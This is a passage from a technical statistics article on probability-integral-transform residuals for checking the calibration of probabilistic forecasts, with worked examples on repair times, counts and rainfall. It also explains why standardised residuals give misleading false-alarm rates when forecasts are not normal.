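# Checking predictive distributions with probability-integral-transform residuals, and where standardised residuals mislead

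## Predictive distributions, percentiles and what calibration means

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody has yet observed, whereas a point forecast gives a single best guess. Meteorologists, central banks and financial risk managers issue probabilistic forecasts for variables such as wind speed, inflation and portfolio value. Checking these forecasts is awkward because each forecast is a distribution and each outcome is a single number. Analysts can get around this with probability-integral-transform (PIT) residuals. To compute one, the analyst finds the outcome's percentile within its forecast distribution, then takes the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes vary continuously, the residuals follow the standard normal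 distribution, whatever shape the forecasts had.

### One outcome, two measures of surprise

Suppose a workshop forecasts a repair time as an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. Short times are the most likely, and a long tail stretches to the right. The standard deviation equals the mean, so it is also 10 days. If the repair takes 30 days, how surprising is that?

Under the workshop's exponential forecast, the chance of a repair lasting more than 30 days is exp(−3), about 5% or 1 in 20. The outcome is therefore at about the 95th percentile, which in a standard normal distribution lies 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. In the exponential forecast, the outcome lies 20 days above the mean, which is two standard deviations. Anyone used to the normal distribution will read that as roughly a 1-in-44 event.

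Some notation makes the two measures precise. The predictive distribution is the full probability distribution that a forecaster states for an outcome not yet seen. Its cumulative distribution function, F, gives for any value y the probability of an outcome at or below y. Here F(y) = 1 − exp(−y/10). The quantile function F⁻¹ runs the other way, from a probability to a value: F⁻¹(0.5) is the median, 6.9 days for this forecast. Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the predictive distribution, and Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then:

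- the standardised residual is z = (y − m)/s;
- the PIT value is u = F(y), a number from 0 to 1;
- the PIT residual is r = Φ⁻¹(u).

For the repair forecast, different outcomes give these values:

| Repair time y (days) | z | u | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.010 | −2.33 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.095 | −1.31 |
| 6.9 | −0.31 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 1.65 |
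| 50 | 4.00 | 0.993 | 2.47 |

In the top row, a repair takes a tenth of a day. Under this forecast, a repair that short or shorter has a 1-in-100 chance, yet its standardised residual is −0.99, which looks ordinary. However short the repair, z cannot fall below −1.

### Calibration and sharpness

One outcome is little evidence of whether a forecaster is any good, since a 1-in-20 event should happen one time in twenty. We therefore check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes over many forecasts. In *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) call a method calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p."

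That definition concerns events, but it also applies to whole distributions. The forecaster gives probability p to the outcome falling at or below the forecast's p-quantile, so this should happen in a fraction p of cases. This event is the same as u ≤ p, so having the right frequency at every p means that the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. "Calibration" without a qualifier refers to this property.

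A central 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value u lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so counting how often that happens checks only that interval. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) point out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that success at 90% does not show that the intervals at other levels are right. Checking whether the PIT values are uniform covers all the levels at once.

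PIT residuals can be used to check calibration but not sharpness, which is how concentrated a predictive distribution is. An analyst can measure sharpness before any outcome arrives, for example from the average width of the 90% intervals. A forecaster who gives the same long-run distribution of temperatures for every day in July may be perfectly calibrated but of little use to someone planning for tomorrow. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore define the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

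### Why the residuals are standard normal

Let Y be an outcome drawn from a continuous distribution F, and let U = F(Y). For simplicity let F also be strictly increasing, so that each probability p between 0 and 1 has a single quantile F⁻¹(p). Then

P(U ≤ p) = P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

The second equality holds because F preserves order, and the third is the definition of F. A variable that falls at or below p with probability p, for every p, is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. (If F has flat stretches the result survives, because outcomes land on those stretches with probability zero.)

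The normal version takes one more line. With R = Φ⁻¹(U),

P(R ≤ x) = P(U ≤ Φ(x)) = Φ(x),

which is the standard normal distribution function. Nothing in either line depends on the shape of F. It can be skewed, have two peaks or stop dead at zero.

The argument assumes that F is continuous and that the outcome comes from F. The distribution function of a count, such as the number of goals in a match, rises in jumps, so u can take only certain values and cannot be uniform unless it is adjusted. The second assumption matters because forecasters usually estimate the parameters of F from data. Dunn and Smyth (1996) state in *Randomized Quantile Residuals* that their residuals are exactly normal "apart from sampling variability" in the estimates.

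The same algebra shows how PIT values depart from uniformity when the forecast is wrong. Suppose the outcome comes from a distribution G with density g, while the forecaster stated F with density f. Then P(U ≤ p) = G(F⁻¹(p)). Diebold and colleagues differentiate this to show that the density of the PIT value at u is g(y)/f(y), where y = F⁻¹(u). So where outcomes are twice as dense as the forecast implied, a histogram of PIT values is twice as high as it would be if the forecast were correct. Bérubé, Datta and colleagues (2021), in *Percentile-Based Residuals for Model Assessment*, derive the corresponding density of r, which is the standard normal density multiplied by the same ratio, g(y)/f(y).

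They caution that, because the normal density remains as a factor in that formula, the residuals of a faulty forecast can still look roughly bell-shaped. For example, if an overconfident forecaster states normal distributions with standard deviation 2, but the outcomes are normally distributed around the stated means with standard deviation 3, the PIT residuals are exactly normal with standard deviation 1.5. About 19% of them then fall outside ±1.96, where 5% should. The residuals therefore need to match the standard normal in centre and spread as well as shape.

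### The standardised residual as a special case

Bérubé and colleagues show that the standardised residual, z = (y − m)/s, implicitly contains a percentile. A normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s has the cumulative distribution function Φ((y − m)/s), and applying Φ⁻¹ to that percentile gives back z. The standardised residual is therefore the PIT residual we would get if we replaced the real forecast with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation.

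Because Φ⁻¹ is one-to-one, r equals z at every outcome only if F(y) equals Φ((y − m)/s) at every outcome, that is, only if the forecast is normal. For any other forecast, r and z can agree at isolated points where F(y) and Φ((y − m)/s) cross. In the repair example, this happens at about 2.6 and 22.5 days, and z is lower than r between those times and higher outside them.

If the forecast has the correct mean and standard deviation, z has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the shape of F. Standardising doesn't guarantee the rest of the distribution, however, and conventional cut-offs such as ±2 depend on it, so the rate of false alarms can differ from the intended one. Where forecasts are nearly normal, the difference may be too small to matter. Bérubé and colleagues found this in a survey of contraceptive use in Kenya, where each of 111 areas had about 30 respondents. Averaging over that many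 women brought the distributions so close to normal that the two kinds of residual nearly coincided, and the researchers had to cut the data to a 30% sample to show a difference.

### Pooling forecasts on a common scale

A forecaster seldom issues the same distribution twice. The mean changes from one forecast to the next, the spread and shape may change too, and each forecast has only one outcome to compare it with. The true distribution remains unknown even after the event, as Diebold and colleagues stress, and it may also change over time. One outcome is therefore not enough to check a forecast distribution.

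The proof above removes the difficulty because it applies to each forecast separately and always gives the same distribution. If the forecasts are right, a PIT value from a wind-speed forecast in metres per second and one from a forecast of share returns both come from the uniform distribution, so an analyst can put them in one histogram. However, errors in different forecasts can cancel and leave the pooled values looking uniform.

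Dunn and Smyth give a small medical example that uses fitted distributions rather than advance forecasts. They modelled each leukaemia patient's survival time y as exponential, with a mean μ that depended on the patient's white blood cell count and whether the AG factor was present. The residual r = Φ⁻¹(1 − exp(−y/μ)) put all the patients on one scale (the formula printed in the paper omits the second minus sign). A normal probability plot, which compares the sorted residuals with the values expected from a standard normal sample, supported the exponential assumption. A plot of the residuals against cell count was less reassuring, because three patients with high counts stood apart from the rest. Giving those three zero weight changed the estimated slope from −0.30 to −0.84; the standard error was 0.14.

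Diebold and colleagues prove a stronger result for forecasts made in sequence. If each forecast is the correct distribution of the next outcome given everything that came before, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform. This is because the next PIT value is uniform whatever the history, so knowing the history, which includes the earlier PIT values, doesn't help predict it. The result holds even when the outcomes depend heavily on their past, as the volatility of share prices does. Independence can fail at longer horizons. Forecasts made two days ahead overlap, for example, so one unforeseen shock can affect two neighbouring PIT values even if every forecast was correct.

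### Uniform or normal?

Any continuous distribution could serve as the common scale. Reliability engineers often use an exponential one, with values called Cox–Snell residuals. Minitab's *What is a Cox-Snell residual?* defines the residual as minus the natural logarithm of the survival probability, or −log(1 − u). For the repair forecast it reduces to y/10. Each scale is a one-to-one relabelling of the others, so converting between them doesn't change the information, and the choice depends on what people can see on each scale and which tests they want to run.

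Dunn and Smyth recommend the normal scale. They consider the asymmetry of the exponential scale a needless complication. They also object that the edges of the uniform scale create a pattern of their own in a plot and make it hard to tell a large residual from an outlier. PIT values of 0.99 and 0.99999 nearly coincide on a uniform plot, though one marks a 1-in-100 event and the other a 1-in-100,000 event. On the normal scale they sit at 2.33 and 4.26. Dunn and Smyth add that most people have had practice in judging normal variation by eye. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models*, a guide to the R package topmodels, notes that each bar in a histogram of PIT values averages over many observations, so a fault confined to the extreme tails may not show, and that a plot on the normal scale is clearly better at exposing it.

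The uniform scale is still useful because its histogram shows coverage directly. With 20 bars, the middle ten hold the outcomes that fell inside the central 50% intervals. Gneiting and colleagues think the normal transformation has an obvious advantage for formal tests of independence but "seems to make little difference otherwise." That is fair for the middle of the distribution, but Dunn and Smyth make a better case for using the normal scale to find outliers and tail faults.

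### Where the method came from

These residuals have many names because statisticians in several fields arrived at them. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933, but the usual reference is Rosenblatt (1952). His *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* turned dependent variables into independent uniform ones by taking the percentile of each given those before it, and proposed goodness-of-fit tests on the result. *A General Definition of Residuals* (Cox and Snell, 1968) brought the idea into regression. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed using the PIT value to judge forecasters solely by their forecasts and the outcomes. In 1985 J. Q. Smith used Φ⁻¹(u) to check time-series models for independence. Dunn and Smyth named this normal version the "quantile residual" in 1996 and extended it to counts by adding a random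 element. Their residual is a special case of what Cox and Snell called "crude" residuals. In 1998 Diebold and colleagues brought PIT values to economic and financial forecasting. The terms and symbols still vary. Diebold and colleagues write z for the PIT value, while the topmodels guide uses "PIT residual" for u itself. Bérubé and colleagues, who use the term percentile-based residuals, compared how often r and z each reject a correct forecast.

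## Computing the residual from a formula, from simulations and for counts

A forecaster may supply a distribution as a formula, a few quantiles or a set of simulated outcomes. The method for finding u depends on the form of the forecast and on whether the outcome varies continuously, but the last step, r = Φ⁻¹(u), is always the same.

### From a formula

If the predictive distribution function F has a formula, the analyst evaluates it at the outcome y to get the residual u. Statistical software includes F for all the common distributions. If the forecaster supplies only a density, integrating it numerically up to y gives the same number.

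The residual r for a mixture forecast is computed from the weighted average of its components' PIT values. Suppose a forecast gives equal weight to two scenarios, both normal with standard deviation 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 4. For an outcome of 4, the scenarios' PIT values are 0.99997 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75, so r is 0.67. Averaging the two scenarios' residuals, 4 and 0, would wrongly give 2.

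Double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 from a probability within about 10⁻¹⁶ of it, so far out in the upper tail F(y) is computed as exactly 1 and r as infinity. In the repair example, with its exponential forecast and mean of 10 days, this happens for a repair of 400 days. The solution is to compute the probability above y directly, here exp(−40) or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and use r = −Φ⁻¹(1 − F(y)), which gives 8.6. Benavides, Muñoz-López and colleagues (2026), in *Count-Model Validation and Vector NSI Inference with Public Conus+ Reactor Spectra*, used a simpler safeguard when they reanalysed neutrino counts from a Swiss nuclear reactor. They kept every PIT value at least one unit of machine precision away from 0 and 1, which limits the residuals to about ±8.1. This limit matters little, because a residual near 8 is already enough to reject the forecast.

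### From a few quantiles

Suppose the workshop gave only the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of its forecast, which are 0.5, 2.9, 6.9, 13.9 and 30.0 days. A repair of 20 days lies about 38% of the way from the 75th percentile to the 95th. Linear interpolation gives u = 0.826 and r = 0.94, while the full formula gives 0.865 and 1.10. The values differ because linear interpolation spreads the probability evenly between the two percentiles, but an exponential density is higher near the lower one. Interpolating between the matching normal quantiles, 0.67 and 1.64, is more accurate in this case and gives r = 1.04. More closely spaced percentiles would reduce both errors.

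Beyond the outermost quantile there is nothing to interpolate. A repair of 50 days lies past the 95th percentile, so u is above 0.95 and r is above 1.64. A more exact value requires an assumption about the tail. Each of the following tails passes through the stated 75th and 95th percentiles:

| Assumed shape of the upper tail | r for a 50-day repair |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2.85 |
| Exponential | 2.47 |
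| Power law | 2.12 |

The exponential tail gives the correct answer only because the workshop's forecast happened to be exponential, which someone with only the five quantiles cannot know. An analyst who extends the tail should therefore state the assumed shape and should not call an outcome an outlier based on that assumption.

### From simulated draws

Many forecasts exist only as simulations. Weather centres run their models several times from slightly different starting points. Bayesian software often produces thousands of draws by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a chain of random values that follow the right distribution in the long run. Bérubé and colleagues treat such a collection of draws as the predictive distribution. The obvious estimate of u is then the fraction of draws below the outcome. Kay (2024) gives code for this in *Extracting and visualizing tidy residuals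 from Bayesian models*, a guide to an R package.

Let S be the number of draws, and let k, the rank of the outcome, be the number of draws below it. The plain fraction k/S is 0 when the outcome falls below every draw and 1 when it falls above every draw, and in both cases r is infinite. This can happen even if the forecast is perfect. The outcome and the S draws are then S + 1 independent values from the same distribution. The outcome is equally likely to take any place in their order, so k takes each value from 0 to S with probability 1/(S + 1). With 50 draws, a perfect forecast therefore produces an infinite residual in 2 cases out of 51.

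A simple fix is to use u = (k + 0.5)/(S + 1). This divides the interval from 0 to 1 into S + 1 equal cells, one for each possible rank, and places u in the middle of its cell. With 50 draws, u runs from 0.0098 to 0.9902, so r always lies between -2.33 and 2.33. The table shows how the problem and the limit on r depend on the number of draws.

| Draws S | Chance of an infinite r from k/S | Chance of at least one in 100 independent forecasts | Largest r after the repair |
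|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9% | 98% | 2.33 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 86% | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 18% | 3.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 3.89 |

The cap makes it hard to tell how extreme an outlier is. With 50 draws, an outcome just above the largest draw and one a thousand times larger both get r = 2.33. A residual can reach 4 only with about 16,000 draws or more. The cap also slightly lowers the variance of the repaired residuals, which for a perfect forecast with 50 draws is 0.975 instead of the standard normal's 1.

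An analyst can restore the exact distribution by drawing u at random between k/(S + 1) and (k + 1)/(S + 1), instead of taking the midpoint of that cell. Since the cells are equally likely and equally wide, u is exactly uniform and r is exactly standard normal. Residuals of 3 or 4 become possible again, but their size comes from the random number, not the outcome. Randomising therefore makes a test valid but adds no information about the tail beyond what the 50 simulated draws contain.

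Each MCMC draw is often a set of parameter values, and for each set the model has a formula for the distribution of the outcome. Averaging F(y) over the sets, as with the two scenarios above, gives a smooth estimate of u with no fixed cap. It also reduces simulation noise, which can be considerable. For an outcome whose true PIT value is 0.95, drawing a new set of 50 simulated outcomes would typically change r by about 0.3.

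### A software check that failed correct software

The plain fraction caused trouble in a well-known method for testing statistical software. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, wanted to know whether a program for fitting a Bayesian model really computes the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of the parameters given the data. They proposed the following steps:

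1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior distribution, which describes beliefs before any data.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the program on the dataset to get L draws from the posterior.
4. Let q be the fraction of the draws below the true value, and compute Φ⁻¹(q).
5. Repeat many times, add up the squares of the Φ⁻¹(q) values, and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normals.

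If the program works, the true value is a draw from the posterior, so the same logic applies as for a forecast and its outcome. The test squares the values of Φ⁻¹(q) because software errors sometimes push q towards both 0 and 1, which leaves the average of Φ⁻¹(q) near zero. In one trial, a planted error made the program use the total sample size instead of the size of one group, and every statistic came out extreme.

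However, they proved only that q approaches a uniform distribution as L grows without limit. For any finite L, q can equal 0 or 1, and a single such value makes the sum of squares infinite. Their trials were unlikely to reveal this problem because they used 20 repetitions with 5,000 draws each. With independent draws, the chance of an infinite value was only about 0.8% for any one parameter.

Others met the problem later. In the blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self*, Simpson (2018) recalls that he and his colleagues wanted to compare two Bayesian programs by this method and kept getting bad results even for models they knew worked. He concludes that the 2006 result is "not actually applicable for sample-based inference". In *Cook et al spike at 0*, developers of the Bayesian program Stan puzzled over histograms of q with too many values at 0. One of them eventually reproduced the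 spikes with rounded random numbers, without using Stan. The spike arises partly because the possible values of q don't divide evenly among the bars. With 1,000 draws, q has 1,001 possible values. If a histogram has 200 bars and each includes its right-hand edge, the first bar collects six of those values and every other bar five, so the first bar is 20% too high.

Autocorrelation adds to the problem because successive MCMC draws resemble each other, so a chain of 1,000 draws may carry as much information as a few dozen independent ones. The draws bunch together, and the true value falls outside them too often. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, report that Gelman acknowledged the effect of autocorrelation on the test statistics in a 2017 correction. They also ran the 2006 procedure on a linear regression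 in Stan, which is known to be extremely accurate for such a model. The histogram of q was far from uniform, and so many values were exactly 0 or 1 that the chi-squared test would have failed immediately.

Their replacement, simulation-based calibration, keeps the first three steps and drops Φ⁻¹. It records the rank of the true value among the L draws and compares the ranks with a uniform distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to L. The uniform distribution is exact for any L, provided the draws are independent. To get close to independence, Talts and colleagues thin the chain, keeping only spaced-out draws. They also recommend 999 or 1,023 draws rather than 1,000, because the resulting 1,000 or 1,024 possible ranks divide evenly into the bars of a histogram. Stan's guide, *Simulation-Based Calibration*, now follows this method.

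Simpson adds that the rank result also holds for discrete distributions, which is true if the analyst breaks ties between the draws and the true value at random. Otherwise, a quantity that always equals 0 always has rank 0, because no draw is below the true value.

The same applies to forecasts. An analyst with simulated draws can test the ranks directly, or convert them to r with the midpoint or random version of the repair. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the plain fraction is safe only if no outcome falls outside the range of the draws.

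### When to truncate an infinite residual

An infinite residual can also come from the forecast itself. If a forecast gives zero probability to repairs longer than 60 days and one takes 70, then u = 1 however it is calculated. Bérubé and colleagues suggest that truncating such residuals, for example at ±5, is often appropriate. Truncation keeps the point on a plot, but makes an outcome that the forecaster ruled out look like one with a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.

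Truncation also affects any statistic that uses the size of the residuals. If 99 of 100 forecasts have residuals with a mean square of 1 and the other has an infinite residual, truncating that residual at 5 gives an overall mean square of 1.24, and truncating it at 8.1 gives 1.65. How overconfident the forecasts appear therefore depends on where the analyst truncates. It is better to report the number of infinite residuals first and to truncate only for the plot.

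Infinite values that come from too few draws need the rank repair, not truncation. With 50 draws, truncation would put 4% of a perfect forecaster's residuals at ±5, whereas a standard normal variable goes that far about once in 1.7 million cases. Dropping the points is no better, because the plot can lose the strongest evidence against the model. This happened in one of Kay's examples, where a normal model fitted to data with heavier tails left a single non-finite residual, for an observation outside all the simulated predictions. The plotting software removed it with a warning, though the other points still revealed the misfit.

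### Counts and yes-or-no outcomes

For a count, F rises in jumps, so F(y) needs an adjustment before it can serve as u. For example, a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events such as goals in a match, has cumulative probabilities of 0.368, 0.736, 0.920 and 0.981 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 when its mean is 1. For a fair coin, with tails as 0 and heads as 1, F has only two steps, reaching 0.5 at tails and 1 at heads. Without the adjustment, r is 0 for every tail and infinite for every head.

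**Drawing u at random within the jump.** Dunn and Smyth replace the single value F(y) with a value u drawn uniformly from the interval that the jump covers. This interval runs from a, the probability of an outcome below y, to b, which equals F(y). For two goals under the forecast above, a is 0.736 and b is 0.920, so r lies between 0.63 and 1.40.

Benavides and colleagues prove that u is uniform from 0 to 1 when the forecast is correct. The probability that u falls in a particular interval is the probability of the corresponding count, which equals the interval's length. Within that interval, the density of u is one divided by the length. The product of the two is 1 in every interval, so u is uniform and r is exactly standard normal.

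Dunn and Smyth show the benefit of randomised residuals with simulated data. They generated 60 observations, each the number of successes in three trials, and made the log-odds of success a quadratic function of a predictor. Then they fitted a model with only a linear effect. A plot of deviance residuals, a traditional measure based on how much each observation lowers the likelihood, showed four nearly parallel curves, one for each possible count from 0 to 3, which hid the quadratic pattern. The pattern was clear in a plot of the randomised residuals, and after they added the quadratic term, those residuals showed no pattern.

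The drawback is that a second random draw gives different residuals for the same data. Dunn and Smyth plot four sets and ignore any pattern that does not appear in all of them. Kay animates ten sets and would ordinarily use 50 or 100. *Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit*, a guide to plotting software, notes that redrawing makes little difference with many observations and recommends more draws for small datasets. When comparing two models on the same counts, Benavides and colleagues use the same random numbers for both, so that chance differences between draws do not favour one model.

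Dunn and Smyth argue that randomness is harmless because no decision depends on one particular draw, which is persuasive for overall patterns but not for single observations. In their table of 196 combinations of fathers' and sons' occupations, the combinations with the most negative residuals changed from draw to draw, although the excess of small counts remained. In the coin example, heads gives a u between 0.5 and 1, so the toss determines the sign of r, but its size comes entirely from the random number. About 5% of fair tosses will give residuals beyond ±1.96, even though none of them is an outlier.

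Yes-or-no outcomes do carry information when pooled over many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on half of all days and a 10% chance on the rest, but it rains on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. The randomised PIT values then have density 1.89 in the lowest and highest tenths of the scale and 0.78 in between. Their histogram would be high at both ends, revealing the overconfidence.

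If the count forecast consists of simulated draws, the analyst counts the observed outcome as one more draw and picks u at random from the interval covered by the tied values. With 50 simulated draws, of which 18 are below the observed count and 12 equal to it, that interval runs from 18/51 to 31/51. The numerator of the upper limit is 18 + 12 + 1, where the 1 is the outcome itself.

Bérubé and colleagues avoid randomness by subtracting half the jump from F(y), so that u = F(y) − ½P(Y = y). This is the midpoint of the interval from a to b, and the resulting r is the median of the values that the random draw could give. They motivate the correction with a forecast that puts all its probability on one value. If that value occurs, F(y) is 1, so r is infinite without the correction. With the correction, u is 0.5 and r is 0, as it should be for an outcome that was certain.

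For the fair coin, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.75, so r is −0.674 for tails and +0.674 for heads. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.674², or 0.455. An analyst who expects a variance of 1 would conclude that the forecast distributions are too wide, although the forecast is perfect. For a Poisson forecast with mean 1, the variance is about 0.75, and it approaches 1 as the mean grows and the jumps shrink.

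Feng, Li and Sadeghpour (2020), in *A comparison of residual diagnosis tools for diagnosing regression models*, found the same in a simulation. They generated 1,000 Poisson counts, with a mean that rose and fell with a predictor, and fitted the correct model. The midpoint residuals had variance 0.597, and a Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of normality, decisively rejected them. It did not reject the randomised residuals (p = 0.684). The test ignores centre and spread, so it rejected the midpoint residuals for their clumped and skewed shape, not their low variance. In further simulations with 5,000 datasets each, the false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% for randomised residuals but approached 100% for midpoint residuals as the samples grew.

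One of their comparisons deserves less weight. They rescaled the randomised residuals to have a variance of 1, so the variance they report is exactly 1 under both the right and the wrong model. Anyone checking the width of forecast distributions should leave out this rescaling, since it removes the evidence that the width is wrong.

The midpoint version is still useful for a published list of surprising counts, because it gives the same answer every time. It can also support a fair test if the analyst replaces the standard normal with the correct reference distribution. The analyst can calculate the expected mean and variance of r for each forecast from the stated probabilities, as in the coin example, or simulate outcomes from the forecasts and compute their residuals.

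Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a non-random PIT histogram for counts in 2009. *Graphics for Assessing Goodness of Fit* explains that each outcome contributes to every bar that its interval from a to b overlaps, in proportion to the overlap. It says this is equivalent to averaging over infinitely many random draws.

With ten bars, each head of a fair coin adds 0.2 to each of the upper five bars, and each tail adds 0.2 to each of the lower five. If 100 tosses give 55 heads, the upper bars have height 11 and the lower bars have height 9. This histogram is reproducible and contains no added noise, so the usual error bands for histograms do not suit it. Each of ten bars has a standard deviation of 3 in a histogram of 100 independent uniform values, but only 1 in the non-random coin histogram, where all five bars in each half also move together. Bands designed for independent values would therefore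 be three times too wide and would hide real faults. The non-random histogram also has no residual for each individual outcome, so there is nothing to plot against time or a predictor.

**Transforming twice.** Yang (2023), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, starts from the observation that F(y) is not uniform for a count but still has some distribution, which the model itself implies. If the model has at least one continuous predictor, the forecasts differ from case to case, and over the whole dataset F(y) varies continuously. A second transform, using the distribution of F(y), then makes it uniform. For each observation, the calculation has three steps:

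1. Compute F(y) from the observation's own forecast.
2. For every other forecast in the dataset, find the largest cumulative probability that does not exceed that number, or 0 if there is none.
3. Average these probabilities to get the new u, and apply Φ⁻¹ if a normal scale is wanted.

Suppose a match has one goal and its Poisson forecast has mean 1, so that F(y) = 0.736. There are only two other forecasts, with means 0.5 and 2. Their largest cumulative probabilities that do not exceed 0.736 are 0.607 and 0.677, which average 0.642 and give r = 0.36. A real dataset would have many more forecasts, so the average would be much smoother.

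F(y) is always 1 for outcomes in the highest possible category, so Yang uses an altered version of the transform for those observations. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes and to ordered categories such as stages of a disease.

Yang's simulations support using the method to judge overall fit. With a correct model for counts, the residuals lay close to the normal line in samples as small as 50. Randomised residuals for the same small dataset gave visibly different plots when the random seed changed. When Yang fitted a Poisson model to counts that varied more than a Poisson distribution allows, the plot bent into a clear S shape.

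However, the method fails on the fair coin, where every forecast is the same. F(y) is always 0.5 or 1, and a second transform leaves both values unchanged. Yang reports that even when forecasts vary, plots of the residuals against predictors are not informative and the residuals have limited power to detect a wrong model for the mean. To check the mean, Yang offers a separate plot that compares running totals of the outcomes and of the fitted means.

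For most checks of counts, the random draw is the best default. Its distribution is exact, it works for a single forecast or for identical ones, and it is the only one of these methods that suits plots against a predictor. Feng and colleagues simulated counts with 30% extra zeros and fitted an ordinary Poisson model, and in such a plot the residuals of the zeros formed a visibly separate group. The non-random histogram is also useful for reporting overall calibration, because another analyst will get the same picture. Yang's method is worth adding when the dataset is small and the forecasts vary smoothly.

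### Rainfall and rounded measurements

Daily rainfall is partly discrete and partly continuous, since many days have none and the rest can have any positive amount. Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance of a dry day and, if it rains, an exponential amount with a mean of 5 mm. Then F is 0.7 at zero and 1 − 0.3 exp(−y/5) for y > 0. F jumps only at zero, so only dry days need special treatment.

- On a dry day, u is a random number between 0 and 0.7, and r is below 0.52.
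- On a day with 5 mm of rain, u is 0.890 and r is 1.22.
- On a day with 15 mm, u is 0.985 and r is 2.17.

The residuals are again exactly standard normal if the forecast is right. Using the midpoint instead of a random draw would give every dry day u = 0.35 and r = −0.39, and a perfect forecaster's residuals would then have a variance of 0.58. With randomised residuals, a large positive value is evidence of unexpectedly heavy rain, because wet-day residuals involve no random number. A large negative value comes only from the random draw, because rainfall can't be below zero.

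The same approach works when the outcome is continuous but the analyst knows only a range that contains it. Kay simulates 100 values from a normal distribution and keeps only the whole numbers on either side of each. Ordinary residuals from a model of these data form horizontal stripes. The stripes disappear when Kay instead evaluates the predictive distribution at both ends of each range and draws u at random between the two results. Kay also applies the method to ordered categories, for which the modelling software does not compute ordinary residuals. The categories must have an order because F is undefined without one.

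A reading from a rain gauge that records in steps of 0.2 mm also stands for a range, and a reading of zero may mean anything up to 0.1 mm. Under the forecast above, a zero reading should therefore give a random u between 0 and an upper limit of 0.706 instead of 0.7. That difference is negligible, but coarser rounding can matter, as when an observer records wind speed to the nearest metre per second and the forecast has a standard deviation of about 1 metre per second.

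Random draws within a range also solve the earlier problem of the 50-day repair and the five stated percentiles. The analyst knows u is between 0.95 and 1, and can draw it at random from that range without assuming any shape for the tail. If the stated percentiles are right, drawing u this way for every outcome, each from its own range, gives exactly uniform values. However, this method cannot distinguish a repair of 31 days from one of 300.

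## Standardised residuals when the predictive distribution is not normal

Many software packages report the standardised residual, z, and analysts usually compare it with the standard normal curve, treating values beyond ±2 as unusual and values beyond ±3 as outliers. If the predictive distribution isn't normal, an analyst who does this can reject a correct forecast because its z values don't follow the normal curve (a false alarm), or accept a wrong forecast, often after checking only that z has mean 0 and variance 1 (a missed fault).

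### A correct exponential forecast

An exponential forecast with mean μ also has standard deviation μ, so the standardised residual for an outcome y is z = y/μ − 1. This exceeds x when y exceeds (1 + x)μ, which has probability exp(−(1 + x)) if the forecast is right. The table compares this probability with the one under a standard normal distribution.

| z above | Normal curve | Correct exponential forecast |
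|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 13.5% |
| 1.28 | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| 1.64 | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 3.00 | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| 4.00 | 0.003% | 0.67% |

Large values of z are more common than the normal curve predicts, by a factor that grows quickly with z. If the workshop issues 1,000 correct forecasts of repair times, about 18 repairs will have z above 3, where the normal curve predicts one or two. Someone who investigates all 18 will find nothing wrong with the forecasts.

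The lower tail has the opposite problem. Since z cannot fall below −1, a check for suspiciously short repairs at z < −1.64 never flags anything, not even the earlier repair of a tenth of a day, for which r was −2.33. In the upper tail, a repair of 4μ has z = 3, and a normal distribution has a 1-in-700 chance of a value at least that large. The PIT residual is only r = 2.09, because the forecast probability of a repair at least that long was about 1 in 55.

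A two-sided check can hide both problems. The usual rule, |z| > 1.96, flags 5.2% of outcomes, close to the intended 5%. However, every flagged outcome is a long repair, when half should be short ones.

### The false-alarm rate for any forecast

The same reasoning works for any continuous forecast F. Suppose an analyst wants to flag the top fraction α of outcomes and uses the normal cut-off z > Φ⁻¹(1 − α). In the units of the outcome, this means y > m + s Φ⁻¹(1 − α). If the forecast is right, the probability of a flag is

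1 − F(m + s Φ⁻¹(1 − α)).

The lower-tail rate is F(m − s Φ⁻¹(1 − α)). Bérubé and colleagues point out that the upper-tail rate is too high exactly when the normal cut-off lies below the forecast's own (1 − α) quantile, and too low when it lies above. The table applies these formulas to five correct forecasts. The two-peaked forecast is the earlier mixture of two scenarios, with means 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1 each. In the log-normal forecast, the logarithm of the outcome has standard deviation 1.

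| Shape of the correct forecast | z above 1.64 (should be 5%) | z below −1.64 (should be 5%) | z above 3 (should be 0.13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.13% |
| Exponential | 7.1% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Log-normal | 5.0% | 0% | 1.8% |
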